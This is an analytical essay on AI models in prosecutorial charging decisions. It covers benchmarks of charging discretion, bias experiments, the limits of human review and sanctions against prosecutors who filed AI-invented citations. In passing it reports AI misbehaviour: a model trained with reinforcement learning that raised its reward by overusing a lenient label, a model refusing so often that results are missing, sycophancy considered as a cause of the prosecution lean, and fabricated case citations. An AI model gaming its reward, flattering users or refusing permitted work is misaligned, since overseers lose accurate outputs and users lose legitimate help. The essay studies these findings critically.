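Pulvino and colleagues suggest that models lean this way because of their training text. Police and prosecutors publish charging documents and press releases, and news reports repeat them. Defence lawyers mostly avoid publicity, and cases that end in dismissal or diversion generate fewer documents, so a model learns from a record in which cases usually go forward. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The researchers also considered sycophancy, the tendency of models to produce what the user seems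 to want. On the original reports, however, switching from prosecutor to defence lawyer moved the average by only 3 to 7 points.

### Other models, other leans

GPT-3.5-Turbo is several generations old, and later models may not lean the same way. Lawyers may or may not follow such recommendations, but an office choosing a model should at least know how much models' recommendations differ.

AI models can give very different recommendations on the same legal question. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports an experiment that collected 158,388 recommendations from five models on a classic question in contract law, which is whether someone should break a contract when a more profitable opportunity comes up and money would fully compensate the other side. When the request did not come from a lawyer, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus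 4.1 did so 3.9 percent of the time.

A ministry's lawyer could face the same question about a supplier and might get opposite advice depending on which model the ministry subscribed to. That would give the model's developer some control over public policy. The disagreement also complicates the explanation from training text, because developers train their models on much of the same public writing. If that writing alone determined the models' advice, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 should agree more than they do. Later training, in which developers reward some answers over others, probably accounts for part of the difference.

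In at least one case, models were more lenient than the court. UNC's *AI jury finds teen not guilty* (2025) reports a mock trial, based on a real North Carolina case, in which ChatGPT, Claude and Grok served as jurors. They had to decide whether a teenager who had been present at a crime shared the intent to commit it. All three arrived at a verdict of not guilty because they found little evidence against him beyond his presence. The real judge had convicted him, and the state's Court of Appeals affirmed the conviction. The mock trial suggests that models don't always favour punishment, but it covers only one case, and deciding whether guilt is proved is a different task from deciding whether to spare someone whose guilt is clear.

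### Newer models on real Chinese decisions

The most direct test of discretion comes from China. Researchers who study AI and criminal law usually ask a model to predict the charge or sentence in cases that went to court, a task called legal judgment prediction (LJP). Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Cases LJP Never Sees* that this leaves out every case a prosecutor dropped. Chinese courts acquit fewer than one in a thousand defendants in public prosecutions, so tests that use only court cases rarely include a person who should go free.

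They therefore built PDP-Bench, a set of 4,630 decisions that Chinese prosecutors published between January 2014 and March 2026, covering 190 criminal charges. For each case, the model reads about the suspect, the procedure so far, and the facts and evidence. It then has to choose among four outcomes:

- prosecution
- non-prosecution because the evidence is insufficient
- non-prosecution because the conduct is not a crime or the law bars liability, for example after a time limit has expired
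- discretionary non-prosecution, where the suspect committed a crime but the circumstances are minor and punishment is unnecessary

Three measures describe the results. For discretionary non-prosecution, precision is the share of cases the model gave that label in which the prosecutors had really made that decision. Recall is the share of the prosecutors' discretionary non-prosecutions that the model found. A model can get high recall by giving the label to everybody, or high precision by giving it once and being right. F1 combines the two so that neither trick works:

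F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

It runs from 0 to 1, and a low value on either measure drags it down.

Lu and colleagues ran seven models between February and April 2026. The table shows the F1 scores on the full set.

| Model | Prosecution | Insufficient evidence | No crime or liability barred | Discretionary non-prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
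| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

The best score for prosecution is 0.93, and the best for discretionary non-prosecution is 0.58. The prosecution score is less impressive than it seems because most of the published decisions are prosecutions. A program that always answered "prosecute" would also score well on that label. GPT-OSS-20B, a small model, shows nearly this pattern, scoring 0.91 for prosecution and almost zero on the other labels.

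The second number also needs careful interpretation, because it is hard to score well on rare outcomes. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues ran 100 cases, 25 for each outcome, eight times each. On this balanced set, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 for discretionary non-prosecution, or 0.72 when the instruction included a worked example of each outcome.

Most of that rise may come from the mix of cases. Suppose a model finds 70 percent of discretionary non-prosecutions and wrongly gives that label to 10 percent of prosecutions. On 100 cases of each, it would apply the label correctly 70 times and wrongly 10 times, for an F1 of 0.78. With 1,000 prosecutions instead of 100, the wrong labels would rise to 100 and F1 would fall to 0.52, even though the model's error rates have not changed. Neither mix necessarily matches what a prosecutor sees, so an office would have to test a model on its own caseload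 to know how often the label would be wrong.

Even with a balanced set, GPT-5.4 stayed below 0.47 for discretionary non-prosecution in every setup. Giving models more room to reason before answering often helped with insufficient evidence and legal bars to liability, but for discretion it helped some models and hurt others. Adding legal definitions to the instruction helped three of five models and hurt two, while worked examples helped four of the five.

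Lu and colleagues describe one failure in detail. A driver caused a fatal crash, surrendered to the police, compensated the victim's family and obtained their forgiveness. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the offence and recognised the surrender as a reason for leniency. But it treated the mitigating facts as relevant to sentencing, not to the decision to prosecute, and recommended prosecution, whereas the prosecutors considered those facts a reason not to prosecute.

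The model had the facts, but it may have considered them at the wrong stage. Still, someone had died, and a careful English prosecutor might also have left the mitigation to the court.

The models' weakness in PDP-Bench looks more like trouble telling which provable cases deserve leniency than a fixed preference for charging. Across the seven models, those that did better on a standard charge-prediction test tended to propose dropping more of the cases that prosecutors had taken to court. With only seven models, this is no more than a hint, and developers have released stronger models since.

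### Training a model to be lenient

Lu and colleagues tried one obvious remedy, training a model on more cases that ended in leniency. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score depended on whether the answer had the right format and whether its final label matched the prosecutors' decision. The training set had 2,000 cases, none of them in PDP-Bench, and in one version 55 percent were discretionary non-prosecutions.

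Recall for discretionary non-prosecution rose from 0.16 to 0.95. That would make a wonderful headline for a vendor, but precision fell from 0.37 to 0.14. The F1 score after training was therefore

2 × 0.14 × 0.95 ÷ (0.14 + 0.95) ≈ 0.24

compared with 0.22 before.

For every 100 people whom prosecutors spared as a matter of discretion, the untrained model would find 16 and give the label to about 27 other people, while the trained model would find 95 and give it to about 580 others. Those others would include people whom prosecutors had charged and people whose cases prosecutors had dropped because the evidence was too weak. People in the second group would now have a finding of guilt against them.

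The training reversed the model's bias but barely improved its ability to tell the cases apart. Lu and colleagues think the reward caused this. It was given for a correct label without checking the reasons, and the easiest way to get more reward was to produce the lenient label more often. They suggest rewarding the reasoning as well. That may work, and a larger model might have learned more from the same cases. LegalOne, a Chinese legal model with longer and more varied legal training, scored 0.37 for discretionary non-prosecution, compared with 0.22 for a general model of the same size.

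A supplier that says "We corrected the prosecution bias" could be describing a model that now weighs cases properly, or one that recommends leniency for nearly everybody. A single overall score would barely distinguish this trained model from the untrained one. Only precision and recall together show the change, so a government office has reason to ask the supplier for both.

### Past decisions as the answer key

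All the PDP-Bench scores measure agreement with what Chinese prosecutors decided, as the accuracy figure for the Shanghai charging system may have done. Agreement is a reasonable test for some questions, such as whether a time limit has expired, because they have a right answer and the prosecutors probably got it. But when the law permits either charging or sparing someone, the label records only what an office did, which doesn't establish that the choice was wise or that the other one would have been a mistake.

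Lu and colleagues give two example cases that show the difficulty. In one, prosecutors dropped the case against a man who rode an unlicensed motorcycle with a blood alcohol level of about 108 milligrams per 100 millilitres. He admitted guilt, and nobody was seriously harmed. In the other, prosecutors charged someone who drove an unlicensed three-wheeled motorcycle while drunk. The second driver may have been much drunker (the abridged example gives no alcohol level), which could justify the difference, or the two offices may just have different habits. A model scored against these decisions gets credit for reproducing the difference either way.

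The published decisions are also a skewed sample. Chinese prosecutors publish decisions not to prosecute far less often than decisions to prosecute, and the ones they publish may not be typical. An office might prefer to publish lenient decisions that are easy to defend. If so, a model trained on them learns about leniency mainly from the least controversial cases.

The case descriptions in PDP-Bench come from the prosecutors' own documents, which explain a decision already made. A prosecutor who spares a driver because the family forgave him has good reason to mention the forgiveness, while one who charges a driver may mention it briefly or leave it out. Lu and colleagues removed wording that gave away the outcome, but they could not restore facts that the prosecutor had never recorded. Where a description was too thin to support the decision, legal experts made small additions to it. The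 test is therefore probably easier than real work, in which a lawyer starts from a police file and has to find out whether the family forgave the driver.

Agreement with prosecutors still has some value. A model that contradicts experienced prosecutors in half of all simple cases is probably doing something wrong, and suspects have a legitimate interest in being treated as others were before them. Checking for agreement can expose gross failures, but it is a poor guide to who is right in the remaining cases, where discretion matters.

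Another kind of test needs no answer key. Researchers write a case, change one fact, and see whether the recommendation changes. It should usually change at least a little if the fact is legally relevant, such as a suspect's illness, and should not change if the fact is irrelevant, such as a name.

### Sympathy, hardship and victims

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025), the best-known experiment of this kind, had GPT-4o act as a judge in an international war crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The case had four versions, which differed in whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

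Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had responded in much the same way, while the federal judges did the opposite and were influenced by sympathy. Posner and Saran tried several ways of instructing GPT-4o to decide more like the judges, but none worked. They call GPT-4o a formalist judge, meaning one that applies the legal rule and sets other considerations aside.

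In an April 2026 lecture, Posner said the pattern had held in further experiments, including one on which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. In that experiment, the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, while the human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made factual or legal errors. Posner argued that models learn the "official story" of law because judges publish formal reasons and leave out much of what influenced their decisions.

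Many people would prefer a formalist approach on appeal, because a war criminal's charm has no obvious bearing on how the law should apply. In charging decisions, however, the rules require prosecutors to consider illness, age, coercion and harm to the victim. A model that follows rules closely might do this well, provided its instructions make clear that these facts count at this stage. The finding that sympathy didn't affect GPT-4o's decisions on appeal therefore doesn't show that the model would disregard hardship under a public-interest test. The fatal crash case in PDP-Bench is more relevant, because the baseline instruction listed discretionary non-prosecution as an option and Gemini 3.1 Pro still treated the mitigating facts as a matter for sentencing.

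Models do respond to some facts about people, including facts that shouldn't matter. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5 Instant, ChatGPT 5 Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. One story concerned a student named Lucia, whose classmate borrowed her iPad. In one version the classmate returned it, and in the other she broke it. Lucia behaved identically in both, but the five models rated her moral character between 0.5 and 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale when the iPad was broken. People in earlier research rated victims about half a point higher.

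A prosecutor may properly consider a victim's suffering, but a model that also treats victims as better people might give too much weight to one person's account in a dispute between neighbours who have both behaved badly. Liu did not test whether the effect extends to charging recommendations.

Liu also tested halo effects, in which prestige affects an unrelated judgment. When employees sued a company for discrimination, the models awarded roughly 1.6 to 3 times as much if the company was prestigious, compared with 3 times in human decisions. Whether an expert witness came from Yale or Ohio State affected the models less than it affected people. Of the four models that gave usable answers about a doctor and a receptionist who embezzled money, only DeepSeek V3.1 gave the doctor a substantially longer sentence, by about a year.

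On these measures the models were often less biased than people, which counts in favor of using them. But the evidence is thin, because Liu ran each version only about ten times per model, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused so often that several of its results are missing. The answers also varied a lot between runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards in the discrimination case ranged from $20 million to $325 million. Variation that large is itself a problem for a government, which has a duty to treat like cases alike.

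For *Gender Bias in LLMs*, an experiment on Czech family law, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) described a divorce to four models and asked how the parents should share the care of their children. They then added one of nine facts about one parent, such as depression, secret debts, heavy drinking or violence. The parents were called Adam and Eve in half the runs and Parent1 and Parent2 in the other half, with the same circumstances.

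GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model, recommended much less time with the children for parents who posed a danger than for those with depression or debts. A parent with depression still got 45 to 49 percent of the children's time on average, and one with large secret debts got 46 to 50 percent. A parent who injected drugs got 13 to 18 percent, and one who hurt the children got close to nothing.

The parents' names also changed the answer. When the added fact was violence against the other parent, GPT-5 nano gave Adam about 2 percent of the parenting time and Eve about 22 percent. Without names, the parent in Adam's position got 15 percent and the one in Eve's position got 5, so adding names reversed which parent fared better. Harašta and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, and with at most 20 runs per version and widely varying answers, some of the gap may be chance. Repeating the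 request with the names swapped would help reveal such an effect, but a lawyer handling one family's case will usually ask only once.

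## Why a lawyer's review may not restore the missing judgment

Most offices that use AI on cases have a person review the output before it takes effect. This works if the reviewer notices when the output is wrong and is willing to change it, but reviewers can fail at either step.

Almost none of the experiments on this question have involved practising prosecutors. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) mentions one test in which prosecutors in a large American city used an AI tool for preliminary charging decisions, but the tool only hid identifying details and made no recommendations. Researchers have mostly studied law students, judges and child-welfare staff, and many of the tools gave a number instead of a memo. Conclusions about lawyers who review charging memos are therefore partly guesses based on research in neighbouring fields.

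### How many errors a reviewer has to catch

Suppose an office has 1,000 files with enough evidence to charge but should drop 150 of them in the public interest. An AI tool recommends dropping 60 of those 150 and charging the other 90. The office wrongly charges 18 people if the reviewing lawyers correct 80 percent of the tool's errors, and 63 if they correct 30 percent.

Now suppose that the same lawyers, working without the tool, would wrongly charge 30. They do better on their own unless they would correct at least two thirds of the tool's errors, which is the point where the two methods tie. In general:

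break-even correction rate = 1 − (unaided lawyers' errors ÷ tool's errors)

All these numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them.

| Tool's wrong recommendations to charge | People whom unaided lawyers wrongly charge | Share of the tool's errors that reviewers must correct to do equally well |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 30 | 67% |
| 90 | 75 | 17% |
| 45 | 30 | 33% |
| 30 | 30 | 0% |

Some real offices might do worse than any of these unaided lawyers. If prosecutors decline only 5 percent of their cases, as Alexandra Natapoff said happens in some American jurisdictions, they drop 50 of the 1,000 files and must miss at least 100 of the 150 that should be dropped. They would then do better by following the tool every time than by relying on their own judgment. Nobody knows how many cases those offices ought to drop, but the possibility that they drop too few is a good reason not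 to assume that unaided judgment is safer.

The calculation also assumes that each file has a right answer, although careful lawyers might disagree about many of them. It assumes that the tool never recommends dropping a case that should go ahead, and that reviewers never overturn a correct recommendation. The last assumption overstates reviewers' accuracy. The tool recommends charging in 940 files and is wrong in fewer than one in ten of them, so a reviewer has to find the errors in a long run of sound advice. A reviewer who became suspicious and overturned a tenth of the 850 correct recommendations would drop 85 cases that should have gone ahead.

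### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available signs that it is wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) explain its two forms in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. In a commission error, the person acts on a wrong recommendation and disregards information against it.

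A lawyer reviewing the carer's case could make either mistake. If the memo doesn't mention dependants, the lawyer may not ask about them. Or the lawyer may sign the recommendation to charge even if the interview transcript records that the carer begged to get home to her brother.

A software fault let De-Arteaga and colleagues study both errors in a real office. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect. From August 2016, a tool gave most calls a risk score from 1 to 20. If it put a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. For a time, the tool received some wrong inputs, which made some scores and labels wrong. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers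 had seen and done.

After the tool arrived, the workers investigated 71 percent of the calls for which the correct score would have made investigation mandatory, up from 58 percent before. But they were less likely to follow the tool when it was wrong. They investigated 66 percent of all calls labelled mandatory and 57 percent of those labelled mandatory by mistake. When the tool showed a middling score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of the calls whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30 percent of the others, so they had evidently noticed something that the displayed score did not reflect.

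This is encouraging, and it comes from trained staff making decisions that mattered. But it doesn't give a correction rate for the 1,000 files, because a family with a mistaken label might still have needed a visit. The workers declined to follow 43 percent of mistaken labels. If lawyers corrected the tool's errors at that rate, they would still wrongly charge 51 people, more than the 30 they would wrongly charge without the tool.

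The workers also had advantages that a reviewing lawyer may lack. They could check what the caller had said and look up the family's records themselves, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these advantages probably helped, but could not test each one separately. A lawyer whose memo rests on an AI summary of an AI-written witness statement is further from the people involved.

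Judges have also resisted risk scores. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research and found no sign that judges rely on them too much. In the first randomised field trial, with 1,891 cases, judges who saw a score predicting whether a defendant would miss court or reoffend followed its recommendation 70 percent of the time. That figure doesn't measure the score's influence, because a judge who follows a recommendation may already agree with it. Error rates did not differ significantly between judges who saw the score and those who didn't. In a laboratory study they also cover, people changed their predictions after algorithmic advice in only 7 percent of cases.

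Automation bias may therefore be weaker than lawyers often fear, at least when the advice is a risk score. With a score, the judge gets an answer to one narrow question and must still supply the rest of the argument. A language model's memo already contains an argument for an outcome, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review excluded tools that generate documents.

### Anchoring on a first draft

A first figure or proposal tends to pull later judgments towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Anchoring doesn't depend on trusting a machine. Experimenters have shifted sentencing decisions with rigged dice, even though the dice were plainly not advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several experiments in which anchoring affected professional judges.

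A lawyer who opens the carer's file with no draft has to ask what should happen to her. If the lawyer starts from a memo recommending a charge, they are more likely to ask whether the same facts give them enough reason to depart from the recommendation and treat her leniently.

AI could also influence judges who never use it. According to a 1975 study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, judges setting bail relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation, although judges say they weigh many factors. If AI changes that recommendation, it may change the judge's decision too.

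Martin (2026), in *When AI quietly hijacks legal judgment*, argues that an AI draft is especially likely to anchor a lawyer's judgment because it looks like something a lawyer would write. The argument is plausible, but Martin offers it as commentary, and an experiment at the University of Minnesota provides some evidence against it.

About 100 law students took part in that experiment, according to Midwest Frontier AI. One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the outset, and the other used it only as a final editor. Students who used AI early did better later, even after losing access to it, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, which also discusses risks in AI-assisted revision. The result surprised the professors and suggests that starting with AI does not always crowd out thought.

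The students, however, were synthesising legal materials and applying rules to facts that someone else had chosen. Minnesota Law Magazine's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* (2026) describes the tasks as more structured than many real assignments. A student could do well on them without having to notice that a relevant person was missing from the file. The claim that anchoring affects charging decisions therefore rests mainly on experiments with judges and simpler anchors, and it needs a direct test.

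### Too little time to check

Reading the 940 files in which the tool recommends charging would take 235 hours at 15 minutes each, or about 63 hours at four minutes each. An office that adopted the tool to save time will be tempted by the shorter review. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased people's reliance on automated advice.

Staff at one California court may have only about four minutes to review a request for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 100 such judgments for debt. Human reviewers working without AI had missed several kinds of error: in 37 cases the papers needed correction before judgment, in four the court should have awarded less, and in another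 four it should not have given judgment at all.

Worledge and colleagues then built an assistant that used GPT-4.1 to check seven legal requirements, such as whether the creditor had sued within the time limit. For each requirement, it gave a recommendation and a link to the supporting passage in the file. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant were 5.6 percent more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9 percent faster than those without it.

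Students working without the assistant were right about the date of the last payment and the time limit 78 percent of the time. The assistant alone was right 86 percent of the time, and the two together were right 88 percent of the time. The students evidently caught some of the assistant's errors, so human review succeeded here, and offices with similar tasks should take that result seriously.

The study showed success on questions whose answers were in the file. A student could click on the link, read the date and see whether the assistant was right. None of the seven requirements concerned whether the debtor could pay and still keep a home. A government lawyer deciding whether to enforce a debt would have to consider that, but the assistant could not link to the answer if nobody had recorded it. Worledge and colleagues also warn that reviewers might come to rely too much on the assistant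 over weeks or months, which a four-hour study could not detect.

The form of AI help also matters. Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 law students legal complaints to assess, with AI highlighting in the text, a one-sentence AI summary, both or neither. Highlighting cut the time by about 30 percent with no measured loss of quality. The summary made no difference, and students with both were slower than those with highlighting alone. Highlighting at least keeps readers in the original document, where they can still see an unmarked sentence about a brother.

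*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), the largest trial, randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant built on Pakistani law, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. Districts with the median level of exposure to judges who had both the tool and the specific training resolved 6.3 percent more cases a year, and appeals fell slightly.

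Pakistan has fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people, so a gain of that size could spare many people a long wait. The gain came with no sign of careless decisions that the losing side wanted to appeal. But appeals are a poor measure of whether a decision-maker overlooked hardship, because a prosecution that a merciful lawyer would never have brought can still end in a legally sound conviction, which the defendant has no grounds to appeal.

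The specific training also seems to have led judges to use the tool more for improving text and less for open-ended legal questions, where checking an answer takes more work. Whether to recommend charges is among the most open-ended legal questions.

### Fluent text taken for reasoning

The carer's memo might include the sentence "The suspect's personal circumstances do not outweigh the need for deterrence." This reads as though someone has weighed the two. But the file may contain almost nothing about her circumstances, in which case the model has produced the usual sentence for that point in a memo. A hurried reviewer could easily assume the weighing has been done.

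*Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) argues that legal professionals are especially prone to this because they may see AI as efficient and impartial, and that they readily accept plausible inventions as fact. It does not test the claim on lawyers. Worledge and colleagues cite experiments in other settings where explaining a model's answer made people more likely to follow wrong recommendations. They conclude that an explanation helps when it lets the reader check the answer, so they built their explanations around quotations.

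The tool in Allegheny County showed workers only a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that an explanation listing the inputs might have exposed the fault, since workers could have seen that the family history was wrong. The explanation might also have satisfied them and kept them from opening the original records. Nobody knows which would have happened, and a well-written memo could have either effect on a lawyer.

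Bad experiences with AI may teach lawyers to check its output, but only for the kinds of mistakes they discover. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India, and those who had found invented citations said they checked AI output more often. The students were reporting their own habits, and careful students may simply find more invented citations. If lawyers do learn this way, they will learn to check citations. But a lawyer who charges someone without knowing that the person has a dependent brother may never find out, and so wouldn't learn from the mistake to check for such facts.

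A label disclosing AI use can also help readers question fluent text. ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* reports that a court commissioner in Maricopa County, Arizona, became more sceptical of arrest narratives after police officers disclosed that AI had helped write them. The commissioner gave one narrative limited weight because it did not explain how much the AI had contributed. In another case, the commissioner released a suspected drunk driver after being unable to tell which parts of the account were the officer's own.

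### Accepting the advice one already agrees with

Reviewers can also reject a lot of advice and still review badly, if they reject only what they dislike. The best-known evidence comes from Virginia, which in the early 2000s began giving judges a score for a convicted person's risk of reoffending. The state hoped to keep a quarter of its nonviolent offenders out of prison, but it let judges ignore the score.

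Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that risk scores changed sentences without detectable gains in public safety or lower incarceration rates. In an earlier version, they reported that people with high scores received longer sentences and people with low scores received shorter ones, but judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

When judges departed from the recommendations, they tended to be more lenient with young defendants and harsher with Black defendants. Leniency towards the young may be a proper use of discretion, because a prediction of reoffending does not account for the view that a 19-year-old deserves another chance. But human review also brought back human prejudice, because the same discretion allowed harsher treatment of Black defendants, which is hard to defend.

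In a simulation by Stevenson and Doleac, following the recommendations strictly would have shortened sentences and reduced imprisonment but slightly increased reoffending. Judged by the state's own goal, the judges' overrides probably made things worse. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm, apparently by picking out relevant details such as aggravating circumstances. Those who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct on release.

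These findings are about judges, and nobody has shown that prosecutors choose which advice to accept in the same way. If they do, the risk is greatest when the tool and the lawyer have the same bias. A prosecutor inclined to charge may question a recommendation to drop a case but accept a recommendation to prosecute with little scrutiny. If the model also leans towards prosecution, the prosecutor would most closely check its recommendations to drop cases, which are the ones least in need of correction.

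### The personal cost of overriding a tool

A lawyer who disagrees with a recommendation may have to write reasons, persuade a supervisor and fall behind on the next file, while agreeing may take only a signature. In Allegheny County, workers needed approval to reject a mandatory label but not to accept one, and this extra step may explain part of the rise in investigations. Workers still overrode a third of those labels.

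A lawyer also risks more by overriding a tool than by following it. If the lawyer overrides it to spare the carer and she steals again, the lawyer's name is on the decision. If the lawyer follows it and the woman loses her job and her brother loses his carer, the office may never hear about it. Even a lawyer who cares about mercy could decide that following the tool is safer for their career.

Accountability could make lawyers less likely to defer to the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people who had to answer to others for their decisions showed less automation bias. Government lawyers often have to answer to superiors and courts. But an office that asks lawyers to explain only their departures from the tool gives them another reason to follow it.

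Public pressure may do little to make review more careful. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 participants in two experiments to evaluate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants saw an algorithm's decisions as less fair than a human's. The gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even with little scrutiny, though for some groups it only narrowed. An office could therefore win most of the public's confidence just by having a reviewer, and would gain little more by giving that reviewer time to read.

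### The false-citation cases

Several American prosecutors have filed court papers containing false citations generated by AI. In Clayton County, Georgia, assistant district attorney Deborah Leslie used AI to draft briefs opposing a new trial for Hannah Payne, who was appealing a murder conviction. Leslie also drafted a proposed order denying the new trial. The judge signed it with the false citations in it, and Payne's lawyer had not noticed them either, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Clayton prosecutor who used AI gets suspended from Georgia Supreme Court* (2026).

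The justices of the Georgia Supreme Court did notice the false cases, and at a hearing in March 2026 they asked Leslie whether the order contained them. Leslie said it did not. The court then listed nine citations that did not exist or did not support the argument. Leslie identified twelve more in the trial briefing and withdrew nine authorities from an appeal brief, according to Law&Crime's *Prosecutor suspended by Georgia Supreme Court for citing fake, AI-generated cases*.

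On 5 May 2026 the court barred Leslie from appearing before it for six months and required extra training. It also vacated the trial judge's ruling, which delayed Payne's appeal, according to CNA's *AI errors in US murder case lead to discipline for Georgia prosecutor*. The judge must write the new order without help from either side's lawyers. The court admonished the district attorney, Tasha Mosley, but two justices dissented from the admonishment because Mosley had apologised quickly and punished Leslie severely. In October, judges in Cherokee County, also in Georgia, began requiring lawyers to disclose AI use in motions, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers when tools used in court* (2026).

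Nevada County, California, had a similar problem in four felony cases in autumn 2025. According to *California Courts Send Clear Message* (Toral, 2026), one brief cited eight cases. Three did not exist, and the prosecutor misdescribed three others. The prosecutor first blamed hasty research and then "scrivener's errors", meaning clerical slips. The Court of Appeal twice refused to impose sanctions, but in January 2026 the California Supreme Court told it to reconsider.

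In August the appeals court appointed a judge to consider sanctions against the district attorney, Jesse Wilson, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (2026). Days earlier, Madison Maxwell, a former prosecutor who had handled three of the four cases, filed a sworn account of how the errors happened. Maxwell had joined the office straight from law school and did not know that a language model could invent cases. According to Maxwell, a supervisor urged prosecutors to use AI but gave them no policy or training, and later refused to let Maxwell report the errors immediately. Maxwell also described a heavy workload, little oversight and symptoms of diabetes, and could not say which errors came from the AI.

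These are allegations from someone trying to avoid a penalty, but they describe time pressure, ignorance of the tool and personal consequences for speaking up. The office has declined to discuss the substance of the case. It says it has taken corrective measures and will work with the court-appointed referee, according to CBS News' *Nevada County DA faces scrutiny after prosecutors allegedly used generative AI*. No decision on sanctions had come by then.

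A Wisconsin judge sanctioned Xavier Solis, the district attorney of Kenosha County, for undisclosed AI use and legal errors in a burglary case. The judge dismissed the charges, but a defence lawyer said this was for lack of probable cause and was unrelated to the AI errors, as CBS News' *Kenosha County, Wisconsin judge sanctions prosecutor over AI use in court filings* reports.

The Clayton and Nevada County cases show that lawyers sometimes skip a simple and plainly required check. In Clayton County, three legal professionals could each have exposed the errors by looking up the cited cases, but none did until the justices asked. These cases are weak evidence of how often this happens. Nevada County's own audit, covering 18 months, found no pattern of such errors beyond the four cases, though it is unclear whether the office has published the audit.

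The false citations also don't show that the lawyers failed to weigh the ethical stakes, because the citations supported legal arguments, such as the argument against giving Payne a new trial. A prosecutor could cite a nonexistent precedent by accident after thinking hard about whether to bring the case. Accurate citations wouldn't show that the prosecutor had considered the defendant's life, either.

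A reviewer can catch a nonexistent case by looking up its citation in a legal database, but nothing in a memo shows that a consideration is missing. A reviewer could check every sentence of the memo on the carer, find no mistake, and still know nothing about her brother.

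## What long reliance does to skills, policy and the power to object

Lawyers often learn to ask about people like the carer's brother by leaving one out of an early memo and having a senior colleague send it back. If a model writes those early memos, junior lawyers may never get that lesson, and the loss would take years to appear. A model's preferences could displace an office's own policy on minor crime just as slowly, and lawyers could gradually lose any practical way to object to a system that produces thousands of decisions.

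### Learning to weigh a case

Senior lawyers can check a model's memo against habits they formed without one, but a lawyer who joins an office today may never form those habits. Like the senior lawyers, the call workers in Allegheny County who questioned mistaken risk scores had learned their job before the tool arrived.

The closest evidence on whether AI prevents lawyers from learning is the University of Minnesota trial, in which students who used AI early did better later without it. The students worked on an unfamiliar topic, restrictions that bind later owners of personal property, and Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* sets out their four tasks:

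- They had up to 75 minutes to turn five legal sources into a memo on the rule. Only one group used AI.
- Everyone then answered six multiple-choice questions with no AI and no sources.
- Everyone had up to 60 minutes to apply the rule to a new client's problem, again without AI.
- Everyone used AI to revise that second memo in 20 minutes.

AI improved students' first memos by 50 to 70 percent, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. The students who had used it showed no loss of comprehension afterwards and wrote better memos for a new client.

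But the students could look at their first memo while writing the second. Those who had used AI had a better first memo to work from, so some of their advantage may have come from better notes rather than better reasoning. The multiple-choice test avoids this problem because the students had no notes. Its result was more modest but still counts against the fear that people who use AI necessarily understand less.

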